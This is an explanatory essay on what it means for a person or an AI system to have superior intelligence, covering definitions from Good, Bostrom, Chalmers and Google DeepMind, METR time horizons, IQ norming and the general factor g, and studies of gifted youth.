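# Defining superior intelligence for humans and machines

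## What is being asked when one mind is called more intelligent than another?

An agent has superior intelligence if it is more intelligent than the people, systems or groups it is compared with. Psychologists and teachers apply the phrase to people with exceptional test scores or gifts. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) apply it to machines, real or imagined, that outdo people at mental work, and they call the extreme case "superintelligence". People disagree about whether the two uses share a meaning, partly because they define intelligence differently, whether by rank on tests, by success at reaching goals, or by how well an agent fits its surroundings.

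A recent case comes from mathematics. In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann conjectured that the prime numbers follow a hidden order, which he tied to the places where his zeta function equals zero. According to the Hindustan Times article *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026), the Riemann hypothesis then went unproved for 167 years. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Two independent groups confirmed it within a day.

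Claude models do much worse at some things that almost anyone can do. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) contains 85 small visual problems, such as counting the regions or the connected pieces in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1%, while Claude Fable 5 solved three of the 85. Fable 5 is not the model behind the Riemann proof. Alpöge used an internal version, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and that version might do better with the pictures. Still, it is common for leading models to do well on very hard problems and fail easy ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions the Riemann proof in its introduction and then shows a picture of coffee mugs. Models from several companies fail to count the mugs without steam rising from them.

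Riemann was a superior mathematician, and he could presumably also do simple tasks such as counting mugs. Someone who calls Riemann superior and someone who calls Claude superior may both be right but mean different things by the word.

### Five gaps in the claim

Nobody could check the sentence "Claude is more intelligent than Riemann was" as it stands, because it doesn't specify what Claude is superior at, to whom, under what conditions and with what resources, by how much, or by whose standard. Every claim that one mind is superior to another has these five gaps, and people mostly fill them silently from context.

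Calling one mind more intelligent than another raises the question of what it is better at. Riemann proposed his hypothesis but never proved it. Alpöge and Claude supplied the proof. By Alpöge's account, he directed the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics. "Better at mathematics" could therefore mean better at posing problems, choosing a line of attack or carrying it through. The breadth of the ability also matters. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), from the newsletter Understanding AI, raises the possibility that the ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis does not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, so that a model could solve the hardest problems and struggle to plan a wedding.

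Whether a mind is superior depends on whom it is compared with, and Riemann, the average adult and every mathematician since 1859 are very different standards. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil made public a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Mathematicians are still checking it. If it is correct, a human had also proved the result.

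Comparisons of intelligence also depend on the *conditions and resources*. Riemann had no computer, and Alpöge had a model that the public could not use. Small changes in the rules of a test can matter too. Kelly and colleagues found that the five best models answered 96% to 98% of their questions correctly on a single try. When the models had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average fell to 85.8%. Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) were more lenient in *HumanSightBench*, a collection of 2,876 picture questions. They counted a question as solved if a model got it right in any one of three tries.

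One question is how much more intelligent one mind is than the other. The word "superior" covers both a mathematician who finishes a proof a month before a rival and one whose proof no rival could have found in a lifetime.

The remaining gap, *by whose standard*, is the easiest to overlook. The Lean checkers settle whether the Riemann proof is correct. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields Medal winner, was "super excited" by the result but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI, and noted that no human yet fully understands it. Someone who values proofs for the understanding they bring will rate this one differently from someone who only wants to know if the theorem is true. Test-builders also choose what to value. Su and colleagues kept only questions that three human checkers had all answered correctly, then removed those that AI models already found easy. The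 best model's score of 27.5% on their counting questions shows a real weakness, but they selected the questions to expose such weaknesses. A test-builder who chose different questions could make humans look just as bad. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, point out that people cannot calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads or talk to dolphins by echolocation.

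### Good's and Bostrom's definitions

Much of the writing on superintelligent machines goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of these activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again, leading to what he called an "intelligence explosion".

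The philosopher Nick Bostrom made "superintelligence" the usual term, and his wording has changed over the years. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998) described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and gave social skill, wisdom and creativity in science as examples. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2009), a short essay, kept the comparison with the best human brains but required a general intelligence that vastly outperforms them in "every significant cognitive domain". Most people now quote the version in his 2014 book, also called *Superintelligence*. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel report it, a superintelligence is an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

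| | Good, 1965 | Bostrom, 1998 | Bostrom, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At what? | All intellectual activities | Practically every field | Virtually all domains of interest |
| Superior to whom? | Any man, however clever | The best human brains | Humans |
| Conditions and resources? | Open | Open | Open |
| By how much? | "Far" | "Much" | "Greatly" |
| By whose standard? | Open | Open | Open, though "of interest" implies that someone is interested |

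Both authors clearly require breadth. They are fairly clear about whom the machine must surpass, although the 2014 wording drops "best", so a reader could take "humans" to mean typical ones. Good's version is more demanding than it looks, because the cleverest person at chess is rarely the cleverest at law or poetry, and the machine has to beat a different person in each activity. No human has ever been superior to other humans in that sense. When people call Riemann superior, they must mean something weaker, or at least narrower.

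Good described the size of the gap with an adverb and gave no unit. He also did not specify conditions or resources, though he clearly had views about them. He thought that his machine "might as well" have a large ordinary computer at its disposal, plus a multimillion-dollar installation for retrieving information, which suggests that he counted such equipment on the machine's side of the comparison. He did not mention what equipment the clever man may use.

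Good did not name a standard either, but his remarks on chess show that he had one. He wrote that a chess program would sometimes beat a grandmaster with a stored opening trap, and that this would be a "hollow victory". He proposed shuffling the pieces on the back row before each game, which by his count gives 1,440 starting positions and makes memorised openings useless. A win from a stored trap counts under the rules of chess, but Good wanted the program to win by working out the position. His definition does not include that requirement.

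Bostrom's definition also differs from Good's in not requiring a machine. In 1998 Bostrom allowed that a superintelligence could be a digital computer, a network of computers or "cultured cortical tissue", and he left open whether it would be conscious. The 2009 essay discusses drugs, genetic selection and better nutrition as ways of raising human intelligence before it turns to machines. Bostrom does require an intellect, which in his view rules out companies and the scientific community. Good was not strict about his own term. Having read that a whale's brain has about three times as many neurons as a human's, he added in brackets that perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent. A whale is not a machine, and a neuron count is not evidence that it surpasses anybody at intellectual activities. The remark was surely half a joke, but it shows how easily the word can be used without regard to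 its definition.

### Classifying, comparing and measuring

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap observed that scientific concepts often develop from a yes-or-no form to a more-or-less form and then to a numerical one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, gives his example of heat, which goes from "warm" to "warmer than" to a temperature of 25 degrees centigrade. Similarly, one can classify a mind as superior or not, compare two minds as more or less intelligent, or measure how much more intelligent one of them is, with each step requiring more than the one before.

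Good's and Bostrom's definitions classify minds by whether they pass a threshold. This requires a way to compare performance within each activity, but not a single scale that ranks every mind.

Comparing two minds overall is harder, because each may be better at something. The ranking then depends on how much weight each ability gets, and test questions don't determine those weights. In tests by Su and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Max overall, by 65.6% to 63.9%. GPT-6 Astra led by 82.5% to 73.1% on "structured visual perception", which includes reading charts, but Qwen led by 62.7% to 58.0% on reading text in images. GPT-6 Astra's lead in the first category is 9.4 points and Qwen's lead in the second is 4.7, so on these two categories alone, anyone who thinks that reading text matters more than twice as much as structured perception should rank Qwen first. The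 two models also received their images at different sizes, which Su and colleagues warn could affect the scores.

No weighting can reverse the ranking in one situation, called dominance, where one agent is at least as good as another at every task considered and better at one or more. Good's "all" would guarantee dominance. Bostrom's "practically every" and "virtually all" would not quite guarantee it, since a critic could put nearly all the weight on the exceptions. Few people would find such a weighting reasonable, but objecting to it means arguing about what is reasonable to value rather than about the scores.

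Measurement requires a scale on which gaps or ratios mean something. In *An Exam for Active Observers*, the human average is roughly nine times the score of the best model, GPT-5.5, which got 10.6%, but this doesn't mean that people see nine times as well. If the exam had another 85 questions that people and models all got right, the same people would score about 98% and the same model about 55%, a ratio of less than two.

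The philosopher David Chalmers relies on measurement more openly than Good or Bostrom. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls a system AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++, or superintelligence, if it is far beyond that. He suggests that "far" could mean at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Ranking minds by intelligence is enough to define AI and AI+, but this definition of AI++ also assumes that the gaps between minds can be compared in size.

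Chalmers acknowledges the assumption and later tries to do without it. He replaces intelligence with a specific capacity, G, such as programming ability. The more G a system has, the more G it can give the systems it builds. He adds a second capacity, H, that people care about, such as some kind of reasoning, and supposes that large enough increases in G bring increases in H. Good's explosion argument can then be made without mentioning intelligence, but it still needs numbers. For Chalmers, a scale measures a capacity if a higher number always goes with more of the capacity, which fixes only the order. Squaring every number on the scale keeps the order but turns a 10% lead into a 21% lead. Calling a machine "10% more intelligent" than its maker therefore also requires degrees on the scale to match degrees of the capacity, a condition that Chalmers mentions in brackets as a possible addition.

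Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that a scale of this kind exists for intelligence as a whole. One could list all types of mental task, weight them and calculate that some system has an intelligence of 3.56 by Model X, but there would always be a Model Y, about as plausible, that gave a very different answer. They apply this argument to the intelligence explosion too, since a curve of exponentially growing intelligence needs intelligence on its vertical axis, which requires a linear order. If they are right, people can still classify minds and sometimes compare them, but can say how much more intelligent one mind is than another only for particular abilities.

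### Three accounts of intelligence

On the *psychometric* account, intelligence is performance on standardised tests. Testers give the same questions under the same conditions to a large sample of people, and usually score each new test-taker against the sample's results. Common IQ scales set the average at 100 and one standard deviation at 15 points, so a score of 130 puts a person above roughly 98% of the population. Superior intelligence, on this account, means ranking high in that population. Many psychologists take the rank to reflect *g*, the common factor that statistically accounts for the positive correlations among people's scores on different mental tests. The comparison class is the population sampled, and the norm is statistical.

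A *functional* account defines intelligence by what an agent can achieve or learn, whatever it is made of, so people, animals and machines are all candidates on the same terms. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, for example, define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and count it as more general when the range of goals and environments is wider. Some functional definitions emphasise success at tasks, and others adaptation to new ones. Chalmers also takes a functional approach, stipulating that only behaviour and dispositions to behave count for his argument, so a system with superintelligent outputs qualifies whether or not it is conscious. On a functional account, one agent is superior to another if it can achieve more goals, or harder ones, in more kinds of environments.

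*Relational* accounts locate intelligence in the relation between an agent and its environment, its culture or the people who evaluate it. "Environment" covers everything outside the agent that its actions affect and that affects its results, including tools and other agents. A language model on a server in the desert with no power supply achieves nothing, and a human at the bottom of the sea achieves little. On a relational account, a claim about how intelligent either of them is remains incomplete unless it specifies the environment and a norm, meaning a shared rule about what counts as good performance. Bostrom's list of ways to raise human intelligence includes notepads, spreadsheets, peer review and the rule that scientists should not attack the person in place of the argument. A relational theorist would count these as part of the intelligence itself.

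## Superior to whom: a typical person, the best person or a whole organisation?

On any account of intelligence, an agent can be superior only in relation to somebody or something. Writers on AI mostly use five comparison classes: the median adult, adults who have the relevant skill, the best individual in each field, all humans, and a large coordinated group. They get harder to beat roughly in that order, but some steps are much larger than others.

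### Typical adults and skilled adults

The best-known scheme for grading AI systems against people comes from researchers at Google DeepMind. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a paper usually known by the next words of its title, "Levels of AGI", rate a system on how well it performs compared with people and, separately, on how wide a range of tasks it can do. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which they describe as a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. Their Level 0 is for things without AI, such as calculators. The other levels are:

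| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None |
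| 5. Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold (protein structures), Stockfish (chess) | None; this would be artificial superintelligence (ASI) |

The last column is out of date. In 2023 Morris and colleagues rated language models as only Emerging at mathematics, three years before Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis.

The word "skilled" makes a large difference. IQ norms rank a person against the general population, but from Level 2 upwards Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. They would judge its English writing against people who are literate and fluent in English. If one adult in a hundred can program, a system that beats half of all programmers beats 99.5% of adults, so whether it is average or extraordinary depends on the comparison group.

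Even specialists sometimes confuse the typical adult with the typical skilled adult. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a later report from Google DeepMind, defines AGI as median human level on most cognitive tasks and equates this with Morris and colleagues' "Competent AGI", which is measured against skilled adults. The median adult cannot write a program or translate a Portuguese contract, so almost any working system beats the median adult at these tasks, but it needs real ability to beat the median programmer or translator.

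"Competent" also understates what Level 2 would require of a general system. A person who was an average lawyer, radiologist, programmer and translator of Japanese would be remarkable, and Level 2 requires that standard on most cognitive tasks. A Competent AGI would therefore already surpass every human in breadth, even if it were not the best at anything. Genewein and colleagues accept something similar one level up, writing that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks, but no higher, would arguably be a form of superintelligence between their AGI and their ASI.

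Morris and colleagues left open which tasks should count and what share of them a system must pass. They expected the share to be very high but probably below 100%, since individual people's abilities are uneven too. *Position* contains no benchmark and describes its placing of example systems as approximate. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses rival definitions of AGI, finds that the link between percentiles and levels needs to be specified further. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the levels, existing efforts still lack robust comparisons with human performance. A claim that a model is at the 90th percentile "in general" is an educated guess until somebody tests a proper sample of skilled adults on a broad set of tasks.

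### The best individual and all humans

Within a single field, beating the best individual is the same as beating all humans. That is much harder than reaching the 99th percentile, which in a field of a million people leaves 10,000 ahead. Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997, yet Morris and colleagues put it at Level 4. That seems fair, because two wins, one loss and three draws are thin evidence that it was better than everyone alive. Stockfish, a modern chess program, is clearly better than any human.

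When a system is judged across many fields, "better than all humans" might mean only that no single person matches it overall, or it might mean, as in Good's definition, that it beats the best person in each field. Morris and colleagues are close to the second, stricter reading, since their ASI does a wide range of tasks at a level that no human can match. They also count skills that people lack altogether, such as communicating with animals or decoding thoughts from brain signals. By that reasoning a bat is superhuman at echolocation, so such skills can't count for much unless the task matters for some other reason.

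If superintelligence means outperforming all humans, no human can qualify, because nobody can outperform themselves. Comparing a person with all *other* humans helps only a little, since at most one person could be superior at any given task and nobody could be superior at virtually all of them. Riemann was therefore not superintelligent, but this follows from the choice of comparison class rather than from any discovery about people. Someone with a brain implant might qualify, but only if "all humans" means all unenhanced humans.

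A definition that covers both people and machines therefore has to let the comparison class vary. The word "tall" already works this way. A tall six-year-old is shorter than a short adult, which confuses nobody because the class is obvious. A psychologist can call a child superior to other children of the same age, a historian can call Riemann superior to other mathematicians of the nineteenth century, and an engineer can call a machine superior to all living people. The drawback is that we can't tell from two true claims of superiority which agent is more intelligent, unless their classes overlap.

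### A research field working for ten years

Genewein and colleagues require an ASI to outperform large collectives of human experts, not just individuals, on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. They chose groups partly because one AI system may consist of millions of copies working in parallel, which makes it hard to say whether it is an individual or a crowd. A system that beat every individual expert at everything but lost to whole research fields would be an ASI under the 2023 scheme but not under their 2026 threshold. Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe co-wrote both papers.

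The 2026 threshold requires an ASI to reliably outperform hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated, expert-level humans. Each group spends ten years on a single problem, using the technology and "cultural artifacts" (such as textbooks) available in 2010. The ASI must also work faster, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. Against 20,000 experts, it would have to achieve more in about a year than they could in ten years, or 200,000 person-years. Genewein and colleagues compare such a group to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation.

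In a footnote, Genewein and colleagues define the group's performance as the best that people recruited from the whole human population could achieve, whether through a group of the optimal size or through the best individual. In 1999 Kasparov won a chess game against more than 50,000 people, who discussed the position online and voted on each move. The best human performance at chess may therefore come from one person, so beating a large group would not be enough under this definition.

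The year 2010 is included because people with better tools and education can do more, so a standard of "what humans can do" rises whenever technology improves. In the extreme case, people could match an ASI at any task by building one and asking it for the answer, so no machine could ever be superior to humans. Genewein and colleagues judge that a group starting with 2010 technology could not build an ASI within its ten years and then use it on the task.

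The fixed date also has a drawback, since it limits what the people may use but not what the machine may use. An AI system in 2040 could draw on thirty years of human discoveries made after the cut-off, and might beat the 2010 group partly because of that extra knowledge. Nobody can run the contest either, because the group is hypothetical. Tens of thousands of experts never spent a decade working together on the Riemann hypothesis, for example, and it is hard to say what they would have managed.

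Genewein and colleagues considered another definition, "human obsolescence", under which a system is an ASI if it performs virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of humans. Suppose that a system solves 80 of 100 hard problems, a large group of experts solves 30, and the two together solve 95. The system easily beats the group but is not an ASI by this definition, because the humans still add 15 solutions. Genewein and colleagues note that this bar could be much higher than their own if people can use AI to extend their abilities far into the superintelligent range. They rejected the definition because it could wrongly suggest that people would be obsolete. Even if people could add no cognitive work, they would still be needed to direct the system towards results that they find useful.

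### Companies and democracies as candidates

A group can be superintelligent itself, as well as serve as the standard of comparison. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community in 1998, but his 2014 book allows for "collective superintelligence", a system of many smaller intellects that vastly outperforms any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Bostrom's 2009 essay includes creating more people among the ways to increase humanity's joint problem-solving capacity. No present-day organisation meets the 2014 definition, because present-day organisations are among the systems that a superintelligence must outperform. Bostrom tied this standard to the early twenty-first century, much as Genewein and colleagues later tied theirs to 2010, and remarked that humanity today might come close to superintelligence by Pleistocene standards.

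Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, thinks that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. In a talk reported in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he said that corporations, democracies, religions and cultures "manifest capabilities that humans do not have on their own". His example is Kaizen, a system that Japanese factories adopted after the Second World War. Managers could not teach every line worker everything about making a car, so they taught workers the most relevant information about the wider process and their part in it, which made them better at improving their own steps. Weyl also stresses common knowledge, where everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it, which lets a large community act together.

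Weyl's comparison is with the individual human, and by that standard he is plainly right about many tasks, since no one person can design and build a modern car from scratch. But doing what no individual can do is a weak test. Two people can carry a piano that neither could lift alone, and few would call this superhuman strength. By Genewein and colleagues' standard, a corporation cannot be superintelligent, for the same reason that no human can outperform all humans.

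A common reply to claims like Weyl's is that groups are strong only at work they can divide. Bostrom makes a version of this point in his 2014 book, writing that collective intelligence excels at problems whose parts people can solve in parallel and check independently. Building cars in a factory fits this description, but a proof that depends on one person holding an unfamiliar idea in mind for months may not. A group can do as well as its best mathematician by letting her work on the proof alone, but adding members brings little benefit, so a corporation falls well short of the "virtually all domains" that Bostrom and Genewein and colleagues require. The same limit should apply to an AI system made of a million copies of one model.

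### Measuring AI in human working hours

Whether work can be divided among people also matters for a popular measure of AI progress. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the nonprofit evaluator METR updates as it tests new models, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which the model is expected to succeed half the time, where length is the time a human expert needs. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in an hour. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

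To find the human times, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the time horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of eight hours and a β of 1 should succeed on a third of 16-hour tasks and four-fifths of two-hour tasks. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can produce odd results. METR (2026) warned that a model's 80% horizon can fall because the model has improved at very long tasks.

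Horizons doubled roughly every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. In May 2026 METR warned that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks that should take humans far longer than the original ones.

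An eight-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take humans, not how long the model works. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. A model with an eight-hour horizon isn't necessarily eight times as intelligent as one with a one-hour horizon, because a task that takes eight times as long need not be eight times as hard. The measure works well for tracking models over time against a fixed human standard.

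METR's time horizon is much less informative about whether a model is *superior* to the people who supplied the times. METR averages the times of those who succeeded, so the people who gave up or got it wrong don't affect the result. A model that finishes half of the eight-hour tasks is ahead of skilled people if they finish only 40% of the ones they attempt, and well behind if they finish 90%. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for this reason that models should be compared with humans' own success rates instead of a fixed 50%. METR has played down its data on human success because, it says, the participants had poor incentives to complete long tasks. The paper's argument is right in principle, but applying it requires better data on how often people succeed.

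The comparison group is also narrower than "skilled adults". METR's professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they start each task without knowing the project, like a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew it would often be quicker. Most of the tasks are in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. Results also vary widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

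Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are too unlike real work. A computer can score all of them, none involves other agents, and few require careful use of a limited resource. He is right about what the benchmark leaves out, but he goes too far in concluding that it reveals almost nothing of substance. The November update also added more open-ended tasks, which gave different results. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

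OpenAI's internal figures point the same way. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed under half (46%) of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such data as proof that benchmark horizons badly mislead people about what AI can do. Real work is certainly messier than benchmark tasks, but the hours may not be comparable either. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the company's code, a three-hour task there could take one of METR's newcomers a day or more.

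The measure is least useful at the highest levels, because a task can be placed on the scale only if it has a human completion time, or at least a credible estimate of one. Nobody knows, for example, how many hours a skilled human needs to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

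## Can a test score define superior intelligence?

Like METR's time horizon, IQ has an upper limit on what it can measure. An IQ score ranks a person against other people, and past a certain point there is nobody left to compare them with.

### How testers turn answers into an IQ

Psychologists who build an IQ test first give it to a norming sample, a group that resembles the wider population in age, sex, education and so on. For the fourth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, one of the most widely used tests, this was 2,200 Americans. A later test-taker's number of correct answers, the raw score x, then becomes an IQ in two steps:

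z = (x − m) / s

IQ = 100 + 15z

Here m is the average raw score of people of the same age in the sample, and s is the standard deviation of their scores, which measures how widely the scores spread around that average. Suppose 30-year-olds average 50 correct answers with a standard deviation of 8. A 30-year-old with 62 correct answers has a z of 1.5 and an IQ of about 123. If 70-year-olds average 44, a 70-year-old who also gets 62 right has a higher IQ.

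Test publishers often calculate IQs from ranks. They find the share of the sample that scored below a given raw score, then look up the z-score with the same share below it on a bell curve. This conversion makes IQs follow a bell curve whatever the distribution of the raw scores. IQ therefore looks like a measurement but is mostly what Carnap called a comparative concept. It ranks people, but the 15 points between 100 and 115 need not be the same amount of intelligence as the 15 points between 145 and 160.

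If scores follow the bell curve exactly, each IQ corresponds to a rarity:

| IQ | Standard deviations above average | People at or above it |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1 | 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 741 |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 31,600 |
| 175 | 5 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 190 | 6 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 195 | 6.33 | 1 in 8.3 billion |

The world has about 8.3 billion people, so the most intelligent person alive would have an IQ of about 195. Only one person in 76 billion would reach 200, and about 117 billion people have ever been born. Saying that a machine has an IQ of 250 ranks it within a population far larger than the number of people who have ever lived.

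Real tests reach their limit at much lower scores. A sample of 2,200 should contain about three people above 145 and probably nobody above 160, where the Wechsler scale stops. Higher scores depend on assuming that the bell curve continues smoothly where the testers have no data.

A machine can take the test and be scored against human norms, but if it answers everything correctly, it gets the same top score as any better machine. Adding machines to the norming sample would not help much. Suppose a company made 8.3 billion copies of a model that outscores every human, and testers counted the copies as part of the population. The most intelligent human's IQ would drop from 195 to 100, even though that person's abilities had not changed.

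### What the tests have in common

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated, such as defining words and rotating shapes. The English psychologist Charles Spearman reported this pattern in 1904 and explained it by a general factor, g. If K tests all correlate with one another at the same strength r, the share of the variation in scores that a single component can account for is

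(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

If ten tests all correlate with one another at 0.4, their first principal component, a common estimate of the general factor of intelligence (g), explains 46% of the variance in scores. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) puts the usual human figure at 40% to 60%. He also notes that quite different collections of tests yield nearly the same g, with correlations above 0.95, and that g predicts educational attainment, job performance and health.

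This leaves plenty of variation for more specific abilities to explain. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory arranges them in a hierarchy with g at the top, broad abilities in the middle and more than 80 narrow ones at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities. They include fluid reasoning (solving new kinds of problem), comprehension-knowledge (what a person has learned), visual processing, short-term memory and processing speed, as well as abilities in smell, touch and movement. Two people with an IQ of 130 can have very different ability profiles, and savants have extremely uneven ones.

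Psychologists agree that scores on different mental tests correlate, but not on why. Spearman thought of g as a kind of mental energy, and Arthur Jensen later linked it to the speed or efficiency of the brain. Godfrey Thomson suggested in 1916 that each test draws on many small processes, and that scores correlate because any two tests share some of them. Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006 that abilities help each other grow. For example, a child who reads more learns more words, which makes reading easier. These last two explanations account for the correlations without any general ability. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) calls people who take g to be a real capacity realists, and those who take it to be a useful summary pluralists.

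The American psychologist Edwin Boring avoided this dispute in 1923 by defining intelligence as what the tests test. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) reports that Boring admitted his definition was narrow and meant it to stand until further observation allowed people to extend it. The paper finds IQ unsatisfactory as a universal definition. A finding supported Boring's circular-sounding definition. He held that every test measures a common factor plus some special ability, and that the special abilities roughly cancel out when a tester adds up the scores.

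*Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*, a 2014 paper by van der Maas, Kees-Jan Kan and Denny Borsboom, defends a version of the claim in its title. If abilities correlate because they help each other grow, there is no single thing behind the scores for a test to detect. IQ is then an index, like the cost of living, which summarizes prices without causing them and depends on which goods statisticians include. On this view, there is no "real" intelligence independent of the choice of what to test.

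I think the best case for defining intelligence by test scores is that, in humans, the abilities a test measures predict the rest fairly well, so a psychologist can leave most abilities out of the test. This supports the definition only for people. Somebody still has to check whether the tested abilities also predict the rest in machines.

### Differences within the top 1%

The best evidence that differences in intelligence still matter at high levels comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which Julian Stanley began at Johns Hopkins University in 1971 and David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow later directed. Its findings count against the common view that higher scores make little difference above some threshold, often put at an IQ of about 120. If that view were correct, a psychometric definition of "superior" would identify people who rank higher on a test but differ little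 in any way that matters.

Stanley gave 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, a college admission test for people about five years older. Children in the top 1% tend to get nearly everything right on tests for their own age, so their scores bunch together at the top, but their SAT scores spread across almost the whole range. The first group, from 1972 to 1974, contained children in about the top 1 in 100 for mathematical or verbal reasoning. The cutoff was about 1 in 200 for the second group, from 1976 to 1979, and about 1 in 10,000 for the third, from 1980 to 1983. Children in the third group had to score at least 700 out of 800 in mathematics or 630 in the verbal part before age 13.

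In *Who Rises to the Top?*, Kell, Lubinski and Benbow (2013) followed 320 of the 1-in-10,000 group to age 38. By then 44% had a doctorate of some kind, compared with about 2% of Americans. Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2005) split participants in the top 1% into quarters by their early mathematics scores. They found that the top quarter later earned more doctorates, patents and high incomes than the bottom quarter, and more often got tenure-track science posts at leading universities.

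Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008) found that, among people with the same level of degree, those with higher SAT mathematics scores at 13 later produced more patents and scientific publications. They compared people with similar degrees because high scorers might achieve more only by getting into better universities. Encouragement, money and interest could explain part of the difference, and the SAT is not an IQ test, but the results are hard to reconcile with a threshold at an IQ of 120.

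The study also suggests that a single ranking is less useful among the highest scorers. Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2007) followed 2,409 participants for more than 25 years. The total of the mathematics and verbal scores predicted how much people achieved, and the difference between the two scores predicted in which field. Those stronger in mathematics tended towards science and technology, and those stronger verbally towards the humanities and writing.

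### A norm that moves

An IQ score also depends on when the testers collected their sample. James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, noticed that people who took an old and a new version of a test scored higher against the old norms. In 1984 he calculated that Americans had gained about 14 points between 1932 and 1978. In 1987 he reported gains of 5 to 25 points in a generation across 14 countries. Psychologists call this rise in scores the Flynn effect.

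At 0.3 points a year, the norm rises by one standard deviation in 50 years. A person who scores 130 against a norm from 50 years ago would score about 115 against today's, so the same answers would put them in the top 1 in 6 people instead of the top 1 in 44. A claim of superior IQ therefore needs to specify the date of the norm, much as Genewein and colleagues needed to specify a date for their group of experts. Scores can also fall, as they did among Norwegian men born after the mid-1970s.

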